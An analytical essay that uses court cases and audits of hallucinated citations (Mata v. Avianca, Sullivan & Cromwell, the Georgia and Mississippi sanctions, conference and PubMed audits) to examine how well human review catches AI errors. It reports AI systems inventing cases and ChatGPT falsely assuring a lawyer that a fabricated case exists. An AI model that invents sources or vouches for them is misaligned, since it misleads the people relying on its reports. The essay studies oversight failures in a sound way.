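# Unchecked AI citations as evidence about the limits of human oversight

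## Invented citations and the question they raise about human review

AI systems that write text sometimes cite sources that do not exist or that do not say what the text claims. These are called hallucinated citations, and since 2023 lawyers, judges and other professionals have put their names to documents that contain them. The first case to draw wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York.

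Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers responded on March 1 with a filing that cited and quoted several court decisions to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with some thirty years of practice, had researched and written the filing. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it under penalty of perjury.

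Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. They named seven, and said the few they had found did not support the argument. The court ran its own search and could not find all the cases either. In April it ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. He submitted only excerpts and said that one of the nine could not be found. Neither lawyer disclosed that the cases came from ChatGPT until May 25, after the judge had threatened sanctions.

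Judge Castel (2023), in the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that ChatGPT had made up six of the decisions and that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He faulted LoDuca for signing without any inquiry and both lawyers for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court questioned them, not for the use of an AI tool in itself. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

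### Why a language model invents citations

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed why this produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors. A model can learn whatever recurs, such as spelling and grammar. A detail that appears only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern, so a model that supplies one anyway will usually get it wrong. For a simplified setting, they proved that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training lowers the rate, but developers tend to compare models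 by accuracy scores that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Citations contain both kinds of information. Their format recurs constantly and is reproduced perfectly, but the volume and page number of a minor court decision may hardly appear at all. Consistent with this, Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found that bibliographic details were reproduced almost verbatim for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, and less accurately for papers with fewer.

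Whether a model produces citations, real or invented, also depends on whether the user asks for them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references matched no record in any of three databases. Several of the ten were small, cheap versions, and a spot check found that 8 of 75 references classed as invented were real, so these rates somewhat overstate how often the models invented references. When the prompts covered the same topics without requesting references, the models gave none. Similarly, in Schwartz's chat log, ChatGPT cited no case law in answer to his first question, but produced some once he typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases".

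Measured rates are lower for legal citations, but they have not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations led to no case or to a case with a different name. That share fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

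### Existence checks and support checks

The most notorious invented citation in *Mata* is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It gives the case name and then the decision's supposed location in print, page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The parentheses contain the court, here the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Lawyers often add a pincite, the number of the exact page that supports their point.

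An existence check means looking up whether a cited source exists. The checker types "925 F.3d 1339" into a legal database (Westlaw and Lexis by subscription, CourtListener for free) and compares the result with the name, court and year in the citation. The citation for *Varghese* leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court that starts at page 1291 of the same volume. A careful checker then searches for the name and the docket number, which is the court's own file number. The docket number given for *Varghese* belonged to another case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed to Castel that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. Academic references can be checked in much the same way. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark of real and invented references, searched scholarly databases, publishers' sites and Google Scholar, then compared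 title, authors, venue, year and identifiers.

Looking up a citation in a database takes a person perhaps a minute. The measured times are for software, and Naser's automated lookups took a median of 1.2 seconds each. CourtListener's tool accepts a block of text and looks up every citation in it among some 18 million, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit told lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever", since Westlaw and Lexis accept entire briefs. Berman (2026) quotes the passage in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*.

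Checking whether a case exists can take more than a minute when a search finds nothing. The case may be invented, unpublished or missing from the database, and Liu and colleagues warn that checking a case that does not exist can take significant time. The check also depends on which databases a lawyer can use. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its cheaper service, Fastcase, gave it only limited access to federal cases. Even finding the case in a database can mislead. Castel had attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis at first included its full text, with links for the fake cases it cited, then removed it within a few days. Asking the model itself does not count as an existence check. When Schwartz did so, ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist".

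A support check means reading a cited source to see whether it supports the claim. The checker turns to the cited page of the decision, compares any quotation word for word, and reads enough of the surrounding text to tell whether the court decided the point or only mentioned it. The fake *Varghese* opinion contained references that would pass an existence check but fail a support check. *In re Rimstat* is a real decision at the citation given, but it concerns sanctions against lawyers and does not address the bankruptcy rule at issue. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real Supreme Court decision, but it does not contain the words quoted from it.

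How long this takes depends on the source. Checking a quotation with a correct page reference might take a few minutes, and checking a long opinion with a complicated holding might take an hour. The available timings again come from software. *RefVerifier* (2026) is a tool that fetches the sources of a scientific paper and compares them with the claims that cite them. In a trial on eight manuscripts, it took a median of 634 seconds per paper, and the median paper had 39 references. That is about 16 seconds per reference, more than ten times as long as Naser's lookup, and fetching the sources usually took most of that time.

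Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five types. In a plain-language summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they explain that a database lookup can expose an invented case or a mismatched name, but detecting the other types requires the text of the opinion.

| Type of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a filing by a plaintiff without a lawyer | Existence check |
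| Mismatched name | A Westlaw number cited as *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Existence check, if the checker compares the names |
| Wrong pincite | Page 511 in place of page 514 | Support check, with the official page numbers |
| Altered quotation | "resides within those exclusions" in place of "falls within those carve-outs" | Support check, word for word |
| Misstated holding | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that the opinion does not contain | Support check, by reading the opinion |

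The pincite and quotation examples are ones that Liu and colleagues made up for their test set; the others come from real filings.

### Human oversight and the ways it fails

Human oversight is any arrangement that relies on people to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. A human in the loop is a narrower arrangement, in which a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. American federal courts have this arrangement for lawyers' filings, although it wasn't written with AI in mind. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so LoDuca's signature served as the approval. Avianca's lawyers and the judge, who discovered the fakes, were part of human oversight in the wider sense but were outside the loop, because they saw the document only after it was filed.

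Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. Schwartz described something like this at the sanctions hearing, where he recalled thinking that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere". But a lawyer facing sanctions has reason to claim he was fooled, and Judge Castel did not believe all of Schwartz's account, so experiments give better evidence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulated drone mission in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy fighters. The robot that commented on their choices gave random feedback. Participants' first judgements were mostly right, but they usually changed them when the robot disagreed.

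Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided. A lawyer with a legal database can check alone whether a cited case exists, so invented cases do not pose that problem.

When a review lets an error through, one of four things has happened, and *Mata* has something close to an example of each.

A reviewer may not check the citations at all. LoDuca testified that he read the March filing for "flow" and large grammatical errors, and he opened none of the cases. Lack of time is a common explanation. Liu and colleagues list three cases in which lawyers gave this explanation to a court, and the peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) named it as one reason for checking only some of a paper's references.

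A reviewer may read a filing and still miss the error. LoDuca read the April affidavit with the fake opinions attached and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that they were bogus. Fluent legal prose can fool a more attentive reader too. Above the Law (2025) quotes a special master (an official whom a court appoints to handle part of a case) who found a brief's authorities persuasive or at least intriguing, then looked them up and discovered that they did not exist. Reviewers also miss errors made by people. The software that Liu and colleagues tested found a brief that predates AI drafting and cites volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* for a case in volume 276.

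A reviewer may lack the knowledge to judge what is on the page. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". It opens with a wrongful-death claim and then turns to a passenger left behind by an overbooked flight. Schwartz, who compiled the text for the court, had practised only in state courts, and his own side's brief called him completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question. It is hard to say how much of the nonsense he could have recognised. One of the peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* expected the same difficulty in recognising misused citations in a paper from a completely different area.

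A reviewer may also see an error and not act on it. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and submitted the case to the court anyway. Castel left open whether that search came before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. Neither lawyer moved to withdraw the filing, even after Avianca's reply named the missing cases.

The same cause can produce several of these failures. Automation bias may keep a reviewer from checking a citation at all, and it may also lead a reviewer to explain away a search that finds nothing, as when Schwartz told himself that the case might be unpublished. The failures still need different remedies. More time helps a reviewer who skipped the check because they were rushed, but it does little for one who lacks the knowledge to judge the result.

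*Mata* was one of many such cases. By mid-2026, one database listed more than 1,400 cases in which courts had dealt with AI errors, Scientific American reports. People draw a broader inference about AI oversight from these cases, though it has met serious objections. Trained professionals, with money, reputation and sometimes a licence at stake, let through errors that a minute's search would have exposed. If review fails there, they argue, it looks like a weak safeguard for more capable AI systems, whose mistakes will take more skill and time to find.

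## Counts: court records and audits of whole sets of documents

Most published counts of court cases like *Mata* come from one list, the AI Hallucination Cases database. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law. He collects decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. By late November 2026 he had collected 2,334 decisions, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

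### What the Charlotin database counts

Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision by a court or tribunal. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. He does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

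An entry does not have to involve a penalty. Of the 50 entries that Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 20 ended in a warning alone and nine show no outcome. In one of the 50, a federal case in Kansas, the court never established whether the brief contained a hallucination, but Charlotin's own citation-checking software found at least two.

Many entries also involve errors that checking only whether a source exists would miss. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports a total of 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

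Self-represented litigants account for about three in five of the American entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 named a self-represented litigant and 587 a lawyer. The rest mostly concern experts, judges and prosecutors. Lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the day of the download. The 587 lawyer entries are the ones that matter for professional review, because self-represented litigants have no trained person to check the AI system's output before it reaches the court.

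Vaquill compiled the yearly figures itself, but other numbers are consistent with them. UNC Law Library reported the same 60:40 split in June 2026, when the American total was 1,058. In February a federal appeals court cited Charlotin's figure of 239 American cases involving lawyers, which is close to Vaquill's count of 225 up to the end of 2025.

All of these numbers depend on one man's list, but they can be checked against Westlaw and Lexis, whose editors separately flag decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. In June, Charlotin had about 720 federal cases, Lexis 673 and Westlaw 645, which is fairly good agreement. The state-court figures were much further apart, at about 340, 216 and 152 respectively.

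It is harder to say whether the problem is now shrinking. Charlotin told Scientific American in May 2026 that decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. His later counts, which Robert reports, are 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline probably reflects a delay in adding decisions to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. November's total includes 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin added about 230 of them after 2025 had ended. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow too. He was adding five or six cases a day by that December and told Bloomberg Government that the work was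 "starting to feel a bit too much".

### Why a list of failures gives no catch rate

Calculating how often American lawyers catch hallucinated citations requires knowing how many of their drafts contained one before anybody checked. That number is unknown because nobody records the drafts in which a lawyer looked up a cited case, failed to find it and deleted the citation.

Suppose *D* drafts contained at least one hallucinated citation before review, and *E* of them reached a court with one still in place. The catch rate is then 1 − *E*/*D*. If each database entry stands for one draft, *E* is at least 587. That assumption is only roughly right, since one decision can cover several filings and one filing can lead to several decisions. The database contains no information about *D*.

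Even if every fake that reached a court ended up in the database, so that *E* is exactly 587, that count is compatible with both excellent review and review that misses half the fakes. Lawyers caught 99.9% of the fakes if 587,000 drafts contained them, but only 50% if 1,174 drafts did.

Unnoticed fakes widen the range further. As UNC Law Library points out, the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. If a fraction *q* of filed fakes ends up in the database, then *E*, the number of faulty drafts that got through, is 587/*q*. That is 5,870 if *q* is one in ten and 58,700 if it is one in a hundred.

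| Drafts that contained fakes | Catch rate if the database has every filed fake | If it has one in 10 | If it has one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,174 | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 11,740 | 95% | 50% | impossible |
| 117,400 | 99.5% | 95% | 50% |
| 587,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The impossible combinations are those in which more faulty drafts would have reached the courts than existed.

The top row looks unrealistic in any case. The lowest rate of bad citations that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT was 1.23%. At that rate, a draft with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing a bad one, if the errors are independent. The 1,174 faulty drafts would then come from about 10,000 AI-written drafts, and American lawyers have probably produced far more than that in almost four years. But a larger *D* does not imply a high catch rate unless *q* is also known, and *q* surely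 varies a lot between cases. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often point out the fakes and that judges sometimes discover them. When the other side has no lawyer, the first of these checks is missing.

The growth in the list has the same weakness. Lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but this doesn't mean lawyers became worse at checking. More of them may have used AI, courts may have become more alert, and Charlotin only began collecting cases in April 2025.

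### One documented case per 41,000

The best-known attempt to calculate a rate comes from Clio, which sells AI research software to lawyers. Its article *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases in the court-records service Docket Alarm that began after 1 January 2023. That gives about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or 0.002%. The article recommends Clio's software, so the company gains if lawyers see the risk as small and avoidable with the right tool.

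The division is correct, but Clio names two weaknesses. The 955 include only hallucinations that someone caught, so the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million include every case, even those in which nobody used AI, so the rate among AI-assisted filings must be much higher too.

The denominator also includes a great many civil cases that ended without either side filing a brief that cites precedents, and these could hardly have produced a fake citation. The figure also quickly became outdated. With Vaquill's October count of 1,492, the same 40 million cases would give about one in 27,000.

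Clio's number supports the claim that documented hallucinations are rare compared with the volume of American litigation. Charlotin agrees, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Clio's number doesn't measure how well lawyers review AI drafts, because most of the cases in the denominator may have involved no AI draft.

### Invented references in scientific papers

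Audits of scientific papers avoid part of this problem because auditors check every paper in a set, whether or not anyone has complained about it.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted 741,656 citations from all 17,842 papers that three large language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) published in 2024 and 2025. Software picked out the citations that mentioned one of the conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and compared the cited titles with those in four bibliographic databases. It found no close match for 4,104 citations in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked these by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper.

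The researchers found 295 papers with at least one invented reference. The share of such papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings. These are minimum rates, because software screened out most citations before anyone checked them, and the researchers gave papers the benefit of the doubt. They also warn that an author may have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI.

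All of these papers had passed conference review. Exposing a bad reference takes a minute once somebody suspects it, but reviewers would first have to find it. EMNLP 2025 papers had about 43 references on average. With 3.7% of papers affected, a reviewer would have to check about 27 papers, or some 1,150 references, to find one affected paper. At a minute per reference, that would take 19 hours. Most affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. Sakai and colleagues consider it nearly infeasible for reviewers to find these by hand in the time they have, unless the citations fall within the reviewers' own specialty.

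Other counts for computer science show a similar pattern. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an audit of 56,000 papers, of which 1.07% contained invalid citations, with an 80.9% increase in 2025. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, reports that an independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the much smaller field of computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

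Some conferences now check references themselves. ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, used software to screen submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fake references. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper, so at least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference.

At ACL 2026, reviewers recognised many non-existent references and the organisers rejected those submissions. ACL announced that a check of the final versions then found over 100 accepted papers that still cited non-existent literature. The share of affected papers that reviewers caught depends on how many submissions they had stopped. If they had stopped 100, they caught about half, and if they had stopped 900, about 90%.

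Journals show the same rise from a lower level. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. They scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text journal articles (letter text in beSpacific, *Fabricated citations*). They flagged 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they checked as fabricated (The Decoder, *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*). The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

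A larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher level. The researchers took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and looked for each title in two scholarly databases, then in Google Scholar. People made citation errors long before generative AI, as *GhostCite* (2026) notes, so blaming AI for every untraceable reference would overcount. The researchers therefore treated the share of references that matched nothing before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN (social-science working papers). If the trend held to the end of the year, the four archives took in about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

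The two estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about thirty. Topaz's figures work out at roughly 0.008% of checked references in 2025, far below what Zhao and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because Topaz's team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper would often lack. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high, because their method could pick up any other change since 2022 that made real references harder to match. Both teams see the steepest rise from mid-2024, so the upward trend is much better established than the rate.

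Zhao and colleagues also came closer than anyone else to measuring how often screening catches invented references, because they had documents from before and after two kinds of screening. For arXiv, they obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. They estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in submissions got past moderation, so moderation stopped about 21%. That figure probably overstates how often moderators noticed invented references. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and they may have rejected these manuscripts for other faults, which manuscripts with invented references tend to have.

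For journals, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. Authors, peer reviewers and editors had together removed only about 15% of the hallucinated references. The true catch rate could be somewhat higher, because the sample leaves out preprints that journals turned down, perhaps in some cases over their references. Any real references that the software had failed to match would also have stayed in, lowering the measured rate. Both errors would have to be large to turn 15% into a good result. But the people involved could have checked the references and may not have done so, so the rate doesn't show how many fakes they would find if they looked them up.

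### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Reviewers also miss errors that have nothing to do with AI, and an audit of a Los Angeles court gives an idea of how often. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a decision for the plaintiff without a trial. In debt cases, court staff are supposed to check first that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts.

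They worked with the court's judges and attorneys to write guidelines for seven requirements. For instance, the file must show who has owned the debt, when the debtor last paid, and that the plaintiff sued within four years of that payment. At least three law students independently applied the guidelines to each case, and the majority decided.

Of the 188 judgments, 4% had major defects, such as a claim filed too late, that should have barred judgment. In 10%, the amounts in the papers were inconsistent and the court should have awarded less. And 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and at that volume the 4% alone would mean more than a thousand wrong judgments annually.

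The 188 cases as a whole can't give a catch rate, because the researchers picked about half of them from judgments the court had already granted. They picked the other half (96 cases in one place in the paper, 92 in another) from requests, before knowing the outcome. Six requests in this second group had defects that should have barred judgment, and the court rejected none of them. That is a catch rate of zero, but from very few cases. If the court caught 39% of such defects, it would still miss all six about one time in twenty.

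Some of the defects are also debatable. Before the majority vote, pairs of students agreed about the date of last payment and the time limit in 88% of cases, and about the ownership of the debt in 97%.

Most of the checks are simple: the reviewer compares a date or an amount in the complaint with the same item in an exhibit. But an average file runs to about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys spend around four minutes on each file checking more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds per requirement. The students took 14 minutes per case. The audit did not test whether more time would have helped the court's own staff, but it does show that official review can let through plain errors at a substantial rate even when no AI system produced them.

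The court's staff also rarely had an opposing party checking the same papers. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases cited against their client. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and in nearly all the others the staff's four-minute review is the only check on the plaintiff's papers.

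## Case reports: documents that passed several reviewers

An obvious response to a case like *Mata v. Avianca* is to add another reviewer. If one lawyer doesn't look up a fake case, a colleague, a judge or the opposing lawyers still could. Court records sometimes show who the reviewers were and what each one did, which totals and audits rarely show.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in New York. The firm represented liquidators whom a court in the British Virgin Islands had put in charge of 30 companies linked to the Prince Group, which American authorities call a transnational criminal enterprise. It asked the New York court to protect the companies' assets and to let the liquidators demand documents.

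The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner opposed the motion on behalf of 25 of the companies. Legal Cheek reports that the firm told the court the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge on 18 April. In his letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), he admits that the motion contained AI hallucinations and describes the safeguards that should have prevented them. Lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm tracks completion. They are trained to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these policies.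 A second review, part of the firm's general process for checking citations, also missed the errors.

The letter does not name the people involved. Lat, in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, assumes that a junior lawyer did the research. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'*, a junior lawyer should print out the cases and check each citation, and then a more senior lawyer should do the same. If the firm worked this way, at least two people let the errors through. But Dietderich does not say whether the reviewers opened any of the cited cases, so they may have skipped the check or done it and missed the errors.

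Dietderich attached a schedule of corrections with 42 entries, 21 of them for the emergency motion. Each entry covers one paragraph or footnote, and some contain several corrections. Many concern page numbers or other details of real cases. One entry, for example, changes the citation for *In re Soundview Elite* from volume 503, page 571 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter* to volume 543, page 78, and the year from 2014 to 2016. The 21 entries are not a count of hallucinations, because the schedule does not mark which errors came from AI and the firm believes that people caused some of them, at least in part.

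The other 21 entries correct five more filings in the same case, and the firm says none of those errors came from AI. The firm has an interest in confining the AI problem to one document, but the errors look like ordinary slips. Most are like a wrong paragraph number, though one confuses a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. If the firm is right, its reviewers also missed many mistakes made by people, so automation bias can't fully explain what they missed.

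Despite the AI errors, Glenn granted the liquidators' motion in corrected form on 23 April in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. He did not discuss the errors, and he himself relied on *Soundview Elite*, citing it at its correct location.

Boies Schiller, which caught the errors, had made the same kind of mistake before. In September 2025 one of its partners, John Kucera, took responsibility for a brief against the Church of Scientology that contained a hallucinated case, according to ABA Journal's *Citation errors and hallucinated case turn up in Boies Schiller brief*. Lat adds that the firm later failed to catch AI errors in a filing by lawyers working alongside it in a different case. So it is unlikely that Boies Schiller caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors simply because it is better at checking. Its lawyers had much more reason to look for faults in an opponent's motion than in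 their own side's work. But this is only weak evidence about incentives, because different lawyers at the firm may have handled the three documents.

### Orders that judges signed

American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order the judge will sign. The judge is then the human in the loop for a document one party's lawyer wrote. In two Georgia cases, judges signed orders that cited invented cases.

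In the first case, a divorce, Sufyan Esaam had notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Lynch had cited both cases in an earlier filing, which also contained five other bogus citations.

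On appeal, Shahid's side pointed out the two invented cases. They could have done so sooner, because both were in Lynch's earlier filing, but the opinion mentions no objection before the judge signed. The appeals court cancelled the order and required a new hearing. It made no finding about how the cases got into the order, and said it could only speculate that Lynch had used AI for her appeal brief. The judge may have looked up none of the citations, or looked up some and missed the fakes.

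In the second case, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the briefs opposing the request and the proposed order denying it. The trial judge signed a version of that order in September 2025.

Law & Crime reports that the state's draft had 37 pages and the signed order 33. Leslie told the Georgia Supreme Court that someone had revised her draft. If so, whoever revised it had presumably read at least part of the text and left the invented cases in. That makes this a somewhat better candidate for an example of a reviewer reading a document and missing the error, although an editor can shorten an order without looking up any of the cases it cites.

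Chief Justice Nels Peterson confronted Leslie with the errors at the oral argument in March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as counting at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that do not support the point. Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later, she acknowledged in writing that AI had generated them and that she had not verified them.

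In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) complained about the time the Supreme Court had spent discovering the misconduct. Payne's lawyers had received the state's briefs, which cited the same invented cases, but the opinion mentions no objection from them. The court cancelled the order, told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted, and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

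The elected district attorney's name was also on the briefs, and the majority admonished her office. Two justices dissented on this point. They accepted that she was ultimately responsible for her staff, but argued that she has to be able to rely on them. The disagreement was about blame, but it also bears on how many reviewers the briefs had, because a supervisor's name on a brief doesn't add a check if she relies on her staff to check the citations.

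Leslie's later search for bad citations was also incomplete, even though she knew the state's highest court was watching. After the Supreme Court gave her a list of nine bad citations in the trial court's order, she went back through her trial court briefs and reported 12 more cases that did not support her claims. The court then found at least one she had missed, *Hamm v. State*, and noticed that one of her 12, *Bryant v. State*, appears not to exist.

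### When both sides file invented cases

Opposing lawyers often find the fake citations, as they did in *Mata* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case. But courts cannot always rely on opponents to check each other, as a Mississippi contract dispute shows.

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. In November 2025 the city asked for judgment without a trial, in a filing that cited one invented case. Withers's lawyers opposed the request in a filing that cited two others. The city also challenged the fees that the court had awarded Withers for an earlier dispute, in a filing that cited three more invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find the cases, and in December she ordered all four lawyers to explain themselves. According to the sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, each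 of them first learned of the fakes in their own filings from that December order.

The clearest missed opportunity was the city's first filing, which cited an invented case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Withers's lawyers had to answer the filing and could have embarrassed the city's lawyers by showing that the case didn't exist, so they had every reason to look it up. Nobody did, perhaps because their own drafter was relying on unchecked AI output at the time.

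Each filing also had two signatures. The main lawyers came from other states, and the court's rules require such lawyers to work with a local one, who remains responsible for the conduct of the case. The local lawyer is thus a second reviewer by design. In practice, neither one checked:

| Lawyer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson | Drafted Withers's filing | Used an AI drafting program and did not verify the cases |
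| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local lawyer for Withers | Discussed the substance of drafts with Wilson but did not review the citations |
| Kathryn Williams | Drafted the city's filings | Used an AI research tool and did not verify the cases |
| Mark McClinton | Local lawyer for the city | Did not see the filings beforehand, and did not read them when the court's system notified him |

McClinton had previously let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". Both local lawyers trusted a colleague who had trusted AI. Neither used AI or knew that their colleague did, so automation bias in the usual sense explains little about their conduct.

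Williams was a partner at a firm that, like Sullivan & Cromwell, had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the tool's output. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, which would be part of the explanation if true, but Aycock did not believe her. Wilson could have looked up two citations without knowing anything about AI.

The judge caught the fakes before ruling on the city's requests, and she was the last person who could have. She may have been unusually alert, since her court sanctioned lawyers in two other cases for similar conduct that December. A less suspicious judge might have decided the case on invented law cited by both sides.

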